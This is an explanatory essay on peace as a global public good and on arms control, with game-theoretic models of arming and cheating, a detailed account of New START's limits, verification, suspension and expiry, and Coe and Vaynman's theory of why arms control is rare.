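# Arms control, confidence-building, peacekeeping and dispute resolution as means of providing global peace, and their use for advanced AI

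## What does it mean to call peace a global public good?

Peace between states is the absence of war. Economists and political scientists call it a global public good, meaning a benefit that crosses borders and reaches most countries, including those that did nothing to secure it. They therefore expect governments to supply too little of it. States have four main tools for supplying it. Arms control sets agreed limits on the number, type, testing, placing or use of weapons. Confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of exercises or a direct line between capitals, make rivals less likely to misread each other but don't limit their forces. Dispute resolution uses procedures ranging from talks to courts to settle disagreements between states without force. In peacekeeping, outside personnel watch or secure a ceasefire or settlement, usually with the parties' consent. Researchers now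 ask whether the same tools could serve agreements on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and those that may succeed them.

A public good is non-excludable, meaning no one can keep others from enjoying it, and non-rival, meaning one user's enjoyment does not reduce what remains for the rest. *Global Public Goods* (Long and Woolley 2009), an article critical of the concept, contrasts a sandwich with a lighthouse. The owner of a sandwich can refuse to share it, and whoever eats it leaves none for anyone else. A lighthouse shines for every ship in range, and one ship's use of the light leaves no less for the others.

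Peace between two states comes close to passing both tests. If Ethiopia and Eritrea had avoided their war of 1998 to 2000, their own soldiers and civilians would have gained most, but Sudan would probably have gained too. *Peace as a Global Public Good* (Møller, 2004) reports that the number of Eritrean refugees in Sudan rose from 315,000 in 1997 to about 368,000 in 2000, though the figures do not separate people who fled the fighting from people who left for other reasons. Nobody could have kept Sudan from benefiting from the peace, and Sudan's benefit would not have reduced Kenya's.

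Preventing some wars benefits the whole world. Møller cites research from the 1980s on "nuclear winter", which suggested that even a medium-sized nuclear war might change the climate enough to make the Earth largely uninhabitable for humans. Silwal, Anderton and colleagues, in *The Economics of Conflict and Peace*, also include people not yet born among those who benefit. A government that considers only the benefits to its living citizens within its own borders will undervalue security and spend too little on it.

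These outside benefits are hard to estimate. Elisabeth Sköns, who reviewed the research for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Peace and Security* (2006), found few studies. One of them, which dealt with civil wars, estimated that each conflict costs other countries between $4.5 billion and $54 billion. This twelvefold range mostly reflects how little is known.

### Free riding, and how contributions add up

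No one can exclude a country from the benefits of peace, so a country can enjoy them while others pay, which economists call free riding. Suppose a mediation effort that costs 30 would avert a war, and the peace is worth 10 to each of twenty countries. Together they would get 200 for 30. But any one of them that paid the whole bill would lose 20, and each does better still if the others pay, so the mediation may never happen. A country large enough to get 40 from the peace would have less reason to hold back, because it would gain 10 even if it paid alone. Møller notes that some theorists, including the realist Robert Gilpin, have for this reason looked to a dominant state to provide peace. Such a state also has the leverage to punish free riders.

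How bad the problem gets depends on how countries' contributions combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that they add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, worked out two other rules. Let x₁ to xₙ be the contributions of n countries, and X the amount of the good that everyone ends up with. The economist Paul Collier's chapter in the Task Force volume contains an example of each rule, though Collier does not sort them this way.

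- **Sum:** X = x₁ + … + xₙ. Russia then held most of the world's chemical weapons, and destroying them would have cost about $10 billion. Collier proposed a common NATO fund. A dollar from any member would have destroyed as much as a dollar from any other.
- **Weakest link:** X is the smallest of the contributions. Terrorists who want nuclear material need only one badly guarded store, so the country with the worst locks sets the level of safety for all.
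- **Best shot:** X is the largest of the contributions. A permissive action link is a device that stops a nuclear bomb from detonating without proper authorisation. One version that its makers could safely share would serve every new nuclear power, and ten half-finished versions would serve none.

Hirshleifer showed that, compared with the sum rule, the shortfall is milder for a weakest-link good and worse for a best-shot good. Extra guards in one country do not make up for missing guards in another, so no country can rely on a neighbour's effort. With a best-shot good, each country can wait for another to provide it. Collier found that states with permissive action links were unwilling to release them because they feared giving away details of their own weapons and because most of the benefit would have gone to others. The advantage of weakest-link goods helps little if the weakest country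 is too poor or too corrupt to guard its stores, in which case the others do best to pay for its locks.

### The security dilemma and the arming game

Free riding explains why bystanders do too little, but not why two states that would both prefer peace arm against each other. Political scientists explain this with the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations make another feel threatened and arm in turn. For example, one government buys tanks because it fears an attack, its neighbour sees the tanks and buys its own, and both end up poorer and no safer.

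Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that the security dilemma is weaker when defence has the advantage over offence and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. But Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that if defence has the advantage, even aggressive states will choose defensive forces, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove it is peaceful.

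Not every arms race comes from fear. Collier reports that governments tend to match the share of national income that their neighbours spend on the military, rather than the absolute amount. A government worried about invasion ought to care about the absolute amount, so Collier infers that most are copying a budget benchmark. The extra spending is wasteful whether it comes from fear or imitation.

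A small game shows the incentive to arm. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves or arm. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by showing restraint too. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by showing restraint. Arming is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both arm and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

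States meet more than once, however, and that changes the result. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff that arrives in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower for an impatient government or for one that doubts the relationship will last. Suppose each state restrains itself until the other arms, and after that arms for ever. A state that keeps to restraint gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) today. A state that cheats gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Restraint pays if

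3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3d, or d ≥ 1/3. When d is exactly 1/3, restraint and cheating are both worth 4.5. When d is 1/2, restraint is worth 6 and cheating is worth 5. The threat to arm if the other state cheats is also credible, because once one state has armed, the other does best by arming too.

The discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises with the gain from defecting once. *War and Peace* (2005), the Nobel lecture by the game theorist Robert Aumann, gives an example in which a player can receive 10 every round, or take 100 once and get nothing afterwards as punishment. Cooperation then requires a discount factor of at least 0.9. A weapon expected to bring a decisive victory would likewise raise the discount factor needed for cooperation in the arming game.

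Slow detection also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If B notices A's cheating only after two rounds, A collects 4 twice before the punishment starts, so the condition becomes d² ≥ 1/3 and the threshold for d rises to about 0.58. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) lists late observation among the obstacles to cooperation, along with many players, rare meetings and short horizons.

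War can also come from distrust alone, with no temptation to cheat. The Academy illustrates this with a second game, built on Thomas Schelling's work. Two states at peace get 4 each, and two states at war get 2 each. A state that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3 and the neighbour gets 0. Neither state would attack if it were sure the other would stay peaceful. But if a general thinks the neighbour will stay peaceful with probability p, staying peaceful is worth 4p on average and attacking is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Attacking is the better choice if p is below 2/3. A general who is only 60% sure that the neighbour will stay peaceful therefore attacks, even if the neighbour had no intention of attacking.

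It is often hard to know which of the two games a pair of rivals is playing, because it depends on what each would do if it were certain the other would show restraint, and rivals are almost never certain of that.

### How the idea arose

Economists usually trace the formal theory of public goods to a 1954 article by Paul Samuelson, and national defence became a standard example. Long and Woolley date the phrase "global public goods" to the early 1990s at the latest. Kaul, Grunberg and Stern's *Global Public Goods* (1999), a book sponsored by the United Nations Development Programme, made the phrase popular. The editors argued that aid agencies were already doing global housekeeping that had little to do with poverty, such as dealing with the ozone hole and financial volatility. Gwin (1999) of the Overseas Development Council commented that the book applied an old concept of national government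 to the international realm.

Long and Woolley report that Ruben Mendez, who wrote the chapter on peace, argued that the global public good is peace and security, not national defence. The distinction matters because of the security dilemma, in which an army that is a public good for its own country may threaten a neighbouring one. Mendez did count military spending on peacekeeping as a contribution to the global good. Two years later, *Financing and Providing Global Public Goods* (2001) covered peace and security alongside biodiversity, climate change and AIDS research.

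In 2004, Møller argued that war is in general a "public evil" because it harms people who cannot escape it, and that preventing it is therefore a public good. In Møller's view, the proxy wars of the cold war were a public evil for the people who lived where the two blocs fought them, but not quite a global one, because the governments that backed them escaped the consequences.

By 2006 attention had moved away from war between states. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods named weapons of mass destruction, cross-border terrorism, civil wars with failed states, and genocide as the main sources of global harm, and defined the public good as preventing their spillovers. Collier saw a more basic obstacle than free riding, which was that no single one of these problems hurts every country whose help is needed. Sweden, for instance, might lose more than it gained by tying its aid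 to non-proliferation, since Stockholm is an unlikely target for nuclear terrorists. Collier proposed a "grand bargain" that would combine enough of the problems for every necessary country to gain something.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that much of what is called peace benefits only some countries. Silwal and colleagues observe that an alliance such as NATO provides a club good, since its members share protection that non-members don't get. Møller calls peace "eminently dividable" because every known war, including the world wars, has had neutrals. Long and Woolley extend the objection to peacekeeping, since a mission calms one country or region and the permanent members of the Security Council choose where to send it for their own reasons. Kaul and colleagues had already answered this objection by calling peace the "final" public good and missions "intermediate" ones.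 Long and Woolley regard this as a sleight of hand, and they seem to be right about a mission confined to a single valley.

But countries can free ride on a peace that is not a pure public good if they gain from it without contributing, as Sudan would have done. Long and Woolley recommend the plainer language of externalities, meaning effects on others that market prices do not reflect. The Task Force's references to spillovers are already close to this.

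Deterrence raises a harder problem, because it protects one group by threatening another. Aumann credits the nuclear bombers that the cold-war powers kept in the air around the clock with preventing a hot war, and concludes that disarming would have led to one. If he is right, the threat benefited countries well beyond the two alliances, and Møller accepts that neutral states shared in Europe's long peace. But the fact that deterrence did not fail doesn't show that it was needed, and Møller points to several rival explanations of the long peace. Long and Woolley add that the attacks a deterrent prevents cannot be observed. The evidence therefore cannot justify Aumann's confidence. It does seem safe to say that the absence of nuclear war was a public good, whatever produced it, and that the arsenals were at best a dangerous way of supplying it.

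The strong can also impose peace, and Long and Woolley ask whose peace the world is stabilising, and on whose terms. Denmark avoided a war on 9 April 1940 by surrendering to Germany, and Møller doubts that the resulting peace should be called a good. The commentary *Peace for sale* similarly complains that in recent mediation, elites strike bargains that placate armed groups but rarely address claims of justice. It counts 56 wars in 2024, the most since the Second World War.

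Part of the reply is that the two tests concern who can share in a thing, not whether they like it. Long and Woolley's own example of a public good is a firework display, which everyone can watch, even though people who hate loud bangs would rather do without it. Møller uses "negative" peace, the mere absence of war, arguing that a definition wide enough to include justice would include almost everything. This defence preserves the concept, but it means that showing that a peace is a public good does not show that it is worth having. A resented peace also may not last. Silwal and colleagues recall John Maynard Keynes's warning in 1919 that the harsh terms of the Treaty of Versailles would fuel a later conflict.

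### Which tool for which obstacle

Arms control reduces the incentive to arm. In the arming game, a treaty that lets each side catch cheating within one round instead of two brings the threshold back down from 0.58 to 1/3. Limits on the most decisive weapons reduce what a side can gain by cheating. Getting trustworthy figures is often the first difficulty. When Chile and Argentina agreed to work towards lower military spending, each promised to report its budget using the other's definitions. Schelling also suggested dividing a large bargain into consecutive parts, so that neither side ever has much to gain by breaking it off. The Academy cites this as a possible reason why disarmament tends to be slow.

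Confidence-building addresses misreading. It changes p, the general's estimate of the other side's intentions, but not the payoffs. It can therefore help a great deal when two states are merely afraid of each other, but only a little when one of them intends to attack.

Dispute resolution addresses the underlying dispute. The Academy describes two countries that both claim a patch of territory. Either can seize it by mobilising alone, but if both mobilise there will probably be war, the worst outcome for each. For plausible payoffs, the risk of war falls as the loser's position improves. So a settlement that leaves the losing side with something, such as river access or compensation, makes war less likely even if the winner keeps the land.

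Peacekeeping addresses distrust after fighting, when each side has just seen what the other is capable of and p starts out low. Outside troops who monitor the ceasefire line can tell both sides whether an attack has occurred, though paying for them creates its own free-riding problem. Møller finds the task fairly straightforward after a war between states, or between two well-organised parties to a civil war. It is much harder where some of the fighters never signed the truce and no one agrees where the line runs.

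## How does an arms control treaty limit weapons and check compliance?

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, less destructive if it happens, and cheaper to prepare for. Cutting the number of weapons is a means to these aims, but it doesn't always make war less likely.

What a treaty limits can matter more than how deeply it cuts. Suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, every missile carries ten warheads, and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. The side that fires first can destroy the other's whole force with 20 missiles and keep 80. If both sides cut to ten missiles, the attacker needs only two, so firing first is as tempting as before despite a 90% cut. But if both keep 100 missiles with one warhead on each, an attacker would use all 100 to destroy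 50, so it no longer gains by firing first.

### Kinds of limits

States have agreed on five main kinds of limit.

| What the parties limit | Example | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| How many weapons they have | New START (2010) | At most 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each |
| Whether they have a class of weapon at all | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
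| What they test | Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | No nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water |
| Where they put weapons | Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967) | No nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean |
| How they use weapons | Geneva Protocol (1925) | No use of chemical or bacteriological weapons in war |

Some limits are much easier to check than others. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters debris that other countries can collect. A small underground test can be hard to tell from an earthquake, and in 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell the two apart. A ban on use needs little monitoring because the victims will know if it is broken, but they will know only after the weapon has been used.

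A ban on a whole class of weapons is easier to check than a limit on their number. A single forbidden missile proves a violation of a ban, but an inspector checking a limit needs to know the total. Treaties that set limits therefore usually require each side to list every weapon it has and where it is, so that any unlisted weapon is itself a violation. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, worked this way.

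### The ceilings in New START

The United States and Russia signed New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, in Prague on 8 April 2010. It took effect on 5 February 2011 and gave each side seven years to get under three ceilings:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed delivery vehicles, meaning land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers;
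- 800 launchers, meaning silos, mobile launchers, submarine tubes and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

The last ceiling matters because a country with hundreds of empty silos could fill them quickly and "break out" of the treaty. The treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles, but the parties had to keep them at certain kinds of facility, such as storage depots and repair plants, and could not have them in transit for more than 30 days at a time. Within the ceilings, each side could choose its own mix of forces and replace old weapons with new ones.

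New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried, whereas START I (1991) had assigned each type of missile a fixed number. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count, and the negotiators picked an arbitrary number.

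Under the bomber rule, a force could carry far more warheads than the treaty counted. Take an invented force of 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 240 submarine missiles with four each, and 60 bombers. It has exactly 700 delivery vehicles and counts as 400 + 960 + 60 = 1,420 warheads. With its bombers fully loaded, it could deliver between 2,320 and 2,560. Bombers take hours to arrive and make poor weapons for a surprise attack, which makes the extra warheads less alarming. Still, the 1,550 ceiling did not cover all the warheads each side could use. It also excluded warheads in storage and all shorter-range nuclear weapons.

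### How each side checked the other

Every March and September, the two governments exchanged databases that gave each side's total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. They began counting a new missile when it left the factory, a silo when its door was installed and closed, and a bomber when its airframe left the assembly building.

Between exchanges, each side notified the other when a weapon moved or changed status. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant at Votkinsk, which gave the United States time to observe it by satellite. The two sides had sent more than 2,300 notifications by some point in 2012, the treaty's second year, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, a code that inspectors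 could match to its entry in the database.

Each party could check compliance without relying on the other's word by using satellites and other remote sensors, which treaties call "national technical means". Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide weapons from them, though it could still use weather shelters and its usual covers at missile bases. Satellite images can show how many silos, submarines and bombers there are, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

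The treaty allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Ten of these, known as Type One, were at bases with deployed weapons. On arrival, the inspectors received a list showing how many warheads each missile at the base carried. They then picked one missile, and the hosts opened it so that they could count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect design secrets. Because the list came first, a host that wanted to cheat had to commit to false figures before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose. In the other eight inspections, known as Type Two, inspectors checked spare weapons, confirmed the host's claims about what it had destroyed or converted, and could visit sites it had declared closed.

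START I allowed 28 inspections and New START only 18, which some critics saw as a weakness. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* replied that a Type One visit combined two jobs that had needed separate visits under START I. There were also fewer sites to inspect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives 35 in Russia, compared with 70 under START I, which also covered Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. It quotes Admiral Mullen's remark that there were "almost twice as many inspections" per facility as before, which is true only if each Type One visit counts as two. If each visit counts once, the rate rose about 29%, from 0.40 visits per site to 0.51.

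The parties also agreed to exchange telemetry, the data that a missile broadcasts in flight, for up to five test launches a year. They agreed not to convert missile-defence interceptor silos to hold intercontinental missiles, so Russian inspectors had no need to visit American interceptor silos.

Much of the effort went into making inspections routine. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities*, each side had five days from the treaty's entry into force to list the types of aircraft that would carry its inspectors, and the other had ten days to object. Each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011.

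### How early is early enough?

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the measures in START served both to confirm that forces were within the limits and to detect and deter attempts to break them. No verification system will catch every extra warhead. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification is good enough if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit.

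The arming game shows why time matters. Suppose cheating goes unseen for k rounds, after which the other side arms for ever. The cheater gets 4 in each of the first k rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth

[4(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏ]/(1 − d)

today, where d is the discount factor. Restraint brings 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − d). Restraint therefore pays if 3 ≥ 4 − 3dᵏ, or

dᵏ ≥ 1/3.

| Rounds before detection (k) | Lowest d at which restraint pays |
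|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

The same formula gives a deadline for detecting violations. A government with a d of 0.75 will keep to the treaty if it expects the other side to catch a violation within three rounds, but not if it expects detection to take four. If a round lasts six months, the gap between New START's data exchanges, the other side has 18 months to detect a violation.

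The deadline for detecting a violation also depends on how much the cheater gains. If a side that arms alone gets T instead of 4, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ (T − 3)/(T − 1). For a decisive weapon with T = 10, the minimum d is 0.78 if detection takes one round and 0.92 if it takes three. For a trivial violation with T = 3.1, it is only 0.54 even if detection takes five rounds. This supports Nitze's emphasis on militarily significant violations. Detection can take years for a few hidden warheads without giving anyone much reason to cheat, but it must be almost immediate for a weapon that could win a war.

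How quickly would inspections find something? Suppose a country has 100 sites, five of them are in violation, and inspectors visit 18 at random and never miss a violation at a site they visit. The chance that all five bad sites escape is

82/100 × 81/99 × 80/98 × 79/97 × 78/96 ≈ 0.36,

so the chance of finding at least one is about 64%. If the violations continue and the inspectors draw 18 sites afresh each year, the chance rises to 87% over two years and 95% over three. Reaching 95% in a single year would take 45 inspections.

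The two calculations can be combined by letting a round be a year and q be the chance that a year's inspections expose cheating. A government that cheats for a year gains 1, but with probability q it then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later year, a loss worth 2d/(1 − d). Restraint is worthwhile if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, which means d ≥ 1/(1 + 2q). With q at 64%, the minimum d is 0.44, not far above the 0.33 needed when detection is certain. If only one site in the 100 is in violation, q falls to 18% and the minimum rises to 0.74, so inspections that will probably miss a violation in any given year can still deter a fairly patient government.

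If New START's inspectors chose 18 of 35 sites at random, and two sites were in violation, they would have about a 77% chance of visiting at least one of the two. But a Type One team looked inside only one missile per visit. If a tenth of the missiles at every base carried extra warheads, the team would have a 10% chance of picking one of them on each visit, and a 65% chance of picking at least one in ten visits.

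Real inspectors go where satellite pictures and notifications don't match, rather than choosing sites at random. New START gave inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites, so a careful cheater would keep illegal weapons there. Each side relied on its satellites and spies to watch those places. Some other treaties allow challenge inspections of suspected sites.

### Why treaties let the parties leave

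New START allowed either party to withdraw if it decided for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The withdrawing party had to tell the other what the events were, and the treaty would end three months later.

Few governments would sign an arms treaty without an exit clause, because they can't foresee what a third country will build or what someone will invent. The clause also lets a government that no longer wants the limits leave openly instead of breaking them in secret. In the arming game, a state that cheats gets 4 for a while and leaves its rival with 0. If it gives notice instead, the rival can arm at the same time and both get 1. So a state can't use the clause to get the advantage it would gain by cheating, and the notice protects its rival.

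The exit clause also makes retaliation easier. International law lets a state end a treaty after a serious breach by the other side, but the state may then have to prove the breach, perhaps with intelligence it would rather keep secret. A state that uses the exit clause only has to describe the events it regards as a threat.

Three months is short notice, though, and a country could prepare in secret before giving it. The limit on launchers helped protect against this because new silos and submarines take years to build, but a country could add stored warheads to missiles with room for them much more quickly.

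New START also had a fixed term of ten years, which the parties could extend by up to five. They extended it by the full five in February 2021, so its limits could not bind them past February 2026 without a new agreement.

### Suspension and expiry

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused an American inspection. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*).

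Russia suspended its participation instead of using the exit clause. It promised to stay under the ceilings but stopped sending data and notifications and refused to meet in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for questions about compliance. The United States maintained that the suspension had no legal force and responded with similar measures. According to the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), it withheld its own data in March 2023. In June it stopped sending notifications under the treaty, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and cancelled the clearances for their aircraft. It kept giving notice of missile launches, which a separate 1988 agreement required, and it published its own totals in May.

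The suspension gives some evidence of what inspections and data exchanges had added to satellite monitoring. In the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the US government expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. But it could not certify that Russia had stayed under the limit of 1,550 warheads, and thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. It did not find that this threatened American security.

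Nearly two years after the data stopped, American intelligence could still rule out a large violation but not a small one. By Nitze's standard, that was probably enough for the time being. The finding is limited as evidence because it comes from one side of the dispute, and the suspicion in the unclassified report is based on how close Russia had been to the ceiling, not on any sighting of extra warheads. The State Department also acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt. Still, the last agreed figures became less reliable with each year without them.

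In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the ceilings for another year after the treaty ended. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but Washington never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

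A week later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old ceilings as long as the United States did. This resembles the strategy that sustains restraint in the arming game, but that strategy depends on each side seeing what the other does, and neither had inspected the other's bases for six years. American and Russian negotiators had reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed that they had talked about arms control, but said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension".

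Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, wants New START's successor to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START left out, and to deal with China's growing arsenal. China answered in February that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage and that the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals first. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, cites the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up as key reasons why efforts to extend the treaty failed. Neither reason had much to do with how well the treaty's verification had worked.

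Nothing binding has replaced New START. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint statement, reproduced in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its two sentences on nuclear weapons reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said the next day that the conditions for formal disarmament talks, with or without China, did not yet exist.

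One small sign of movement was that Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. But Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese were still asking whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up.

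Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), is unimpressed by the promised dialogue because the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held one since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Kimball proposes that all five stop enlarging their nuclear forces, especially their long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to load extra warheads onto existing missiles. Satellites could check much of the freeze on missiles and bombers but not the pledge on warheads, and adding warheads could be the fastest way to cheat. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate in February that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia might pull ahead in the resulting race.

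## Why are arms control treaties rare, and do they work?

Most rivals arm without any treaty to limit them. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles.

The usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a government that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in, and inspectors cost far less than an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the obstacle is a transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets useful to a rival. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show inspectors how to attack it.

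### When no amount of inspection will do

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states. B could arm, and A wants to prevent it. In each round they divide something worth 1, such as territory or influence, and A proposes the split. B can try to arm at a cost k, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. A can respond to arming, or to the fear of it, with war or an arms race, which leaves less for the two to share. Under a deal, A offers B a larger share and B doesn't arm. B will keep to the deal if

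d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλ(W − P) − k.

Here d is the discount factor, S is the total A and B save by avoiding conflict, W is what B expects to get once armed, and P is what B gets if A punishes it. The left side is the reward B could lose, weighted by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement.

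As an invented example, suppose d is 0.9, so that everything A and B will ever divide is worth 10 today. Conflict would give A 6 and B 3, and destroy the remaining 1. Once armed, B can expect 8. Each attempt to arm costs B 0.6 and succeeds one time in five. The condition becomes 0.18 + 0.72τ ≥ 0.3, or τ ≥ 1/6. The two can therefore make a deal without inspectors if A's satellites and spies would catch a failed attempt at least 17% of the time.

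If the satellites see nothing, B has to let inspectors in, and what they learn may help A in a war. The deal must then give A at least as much as it could get by exploiting that knowledge, and B at least as much as it could get by throwing the inspectors out and arming. This is the security requirement:

1 + dX − k + d[λW + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − d),

where X is A's value from conflict with the inspectors' knowledge and C is B's value from conflict if it has shut them out. In the example C is 3, so the condition is 4 + 0.9X ≤ 10, and X can't exceed 6.67.

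Now suppose that A's advantage grows in proportion to τ, and that B loses whatever A gains.

| A's gain in war if inspectors saw everything | Lowest τ that deters B | Highest τ that A won't exploit | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 67% | Yes |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | Barely |
| 3 | 67% | 22% | No |

The lowest τ rises because A has better prospects in war and so can spare less to reward B. When the gain is 3, inspections thorough enough to reassure A would also give A a reason to attack.

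If inspectors learned only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting the weapon. With good enough monitoring, A would detect cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by signing. In the arming game, by contrast, a decisive weapon was hard to control because even the fastest detection took a full round.

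### Iraq, battleships and the cold war

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Spying could not provide that proof, as Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors therefore needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

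Almost all of Iraq's obstruction took place at sites like these, and on captured tapes Saddam's officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. The tapes are good evidence of why Iraq resisted, but the claim about the war is weaker, because a 1998 American law had made it policy to support Saddam's removal, an aim that no inspection could have satisfied.

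Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so ordinary spying was enough to monitor them, and the naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) had no inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspectors could have checked, as Allied inspectors had in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept them at home because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

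Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for the idea that governments limited the weapons they thought most offensive. The powers never agreed on which weapons were offensive, and each tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive.

The United States and the Soviet Union considered similar limits on their nuclear forces at two points in the cold war, and agreed only the second time. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers, with inspections in both countries. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept them either. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, the first agreement to limit their long-range missile forces, without inspections. By then both had good reconnaissance satellites, which could see silos and submarines but not the missiles inside, so the agreement limited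 launchers. Better satellites can't be the only explanation because, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which gave it another reason to refuse.

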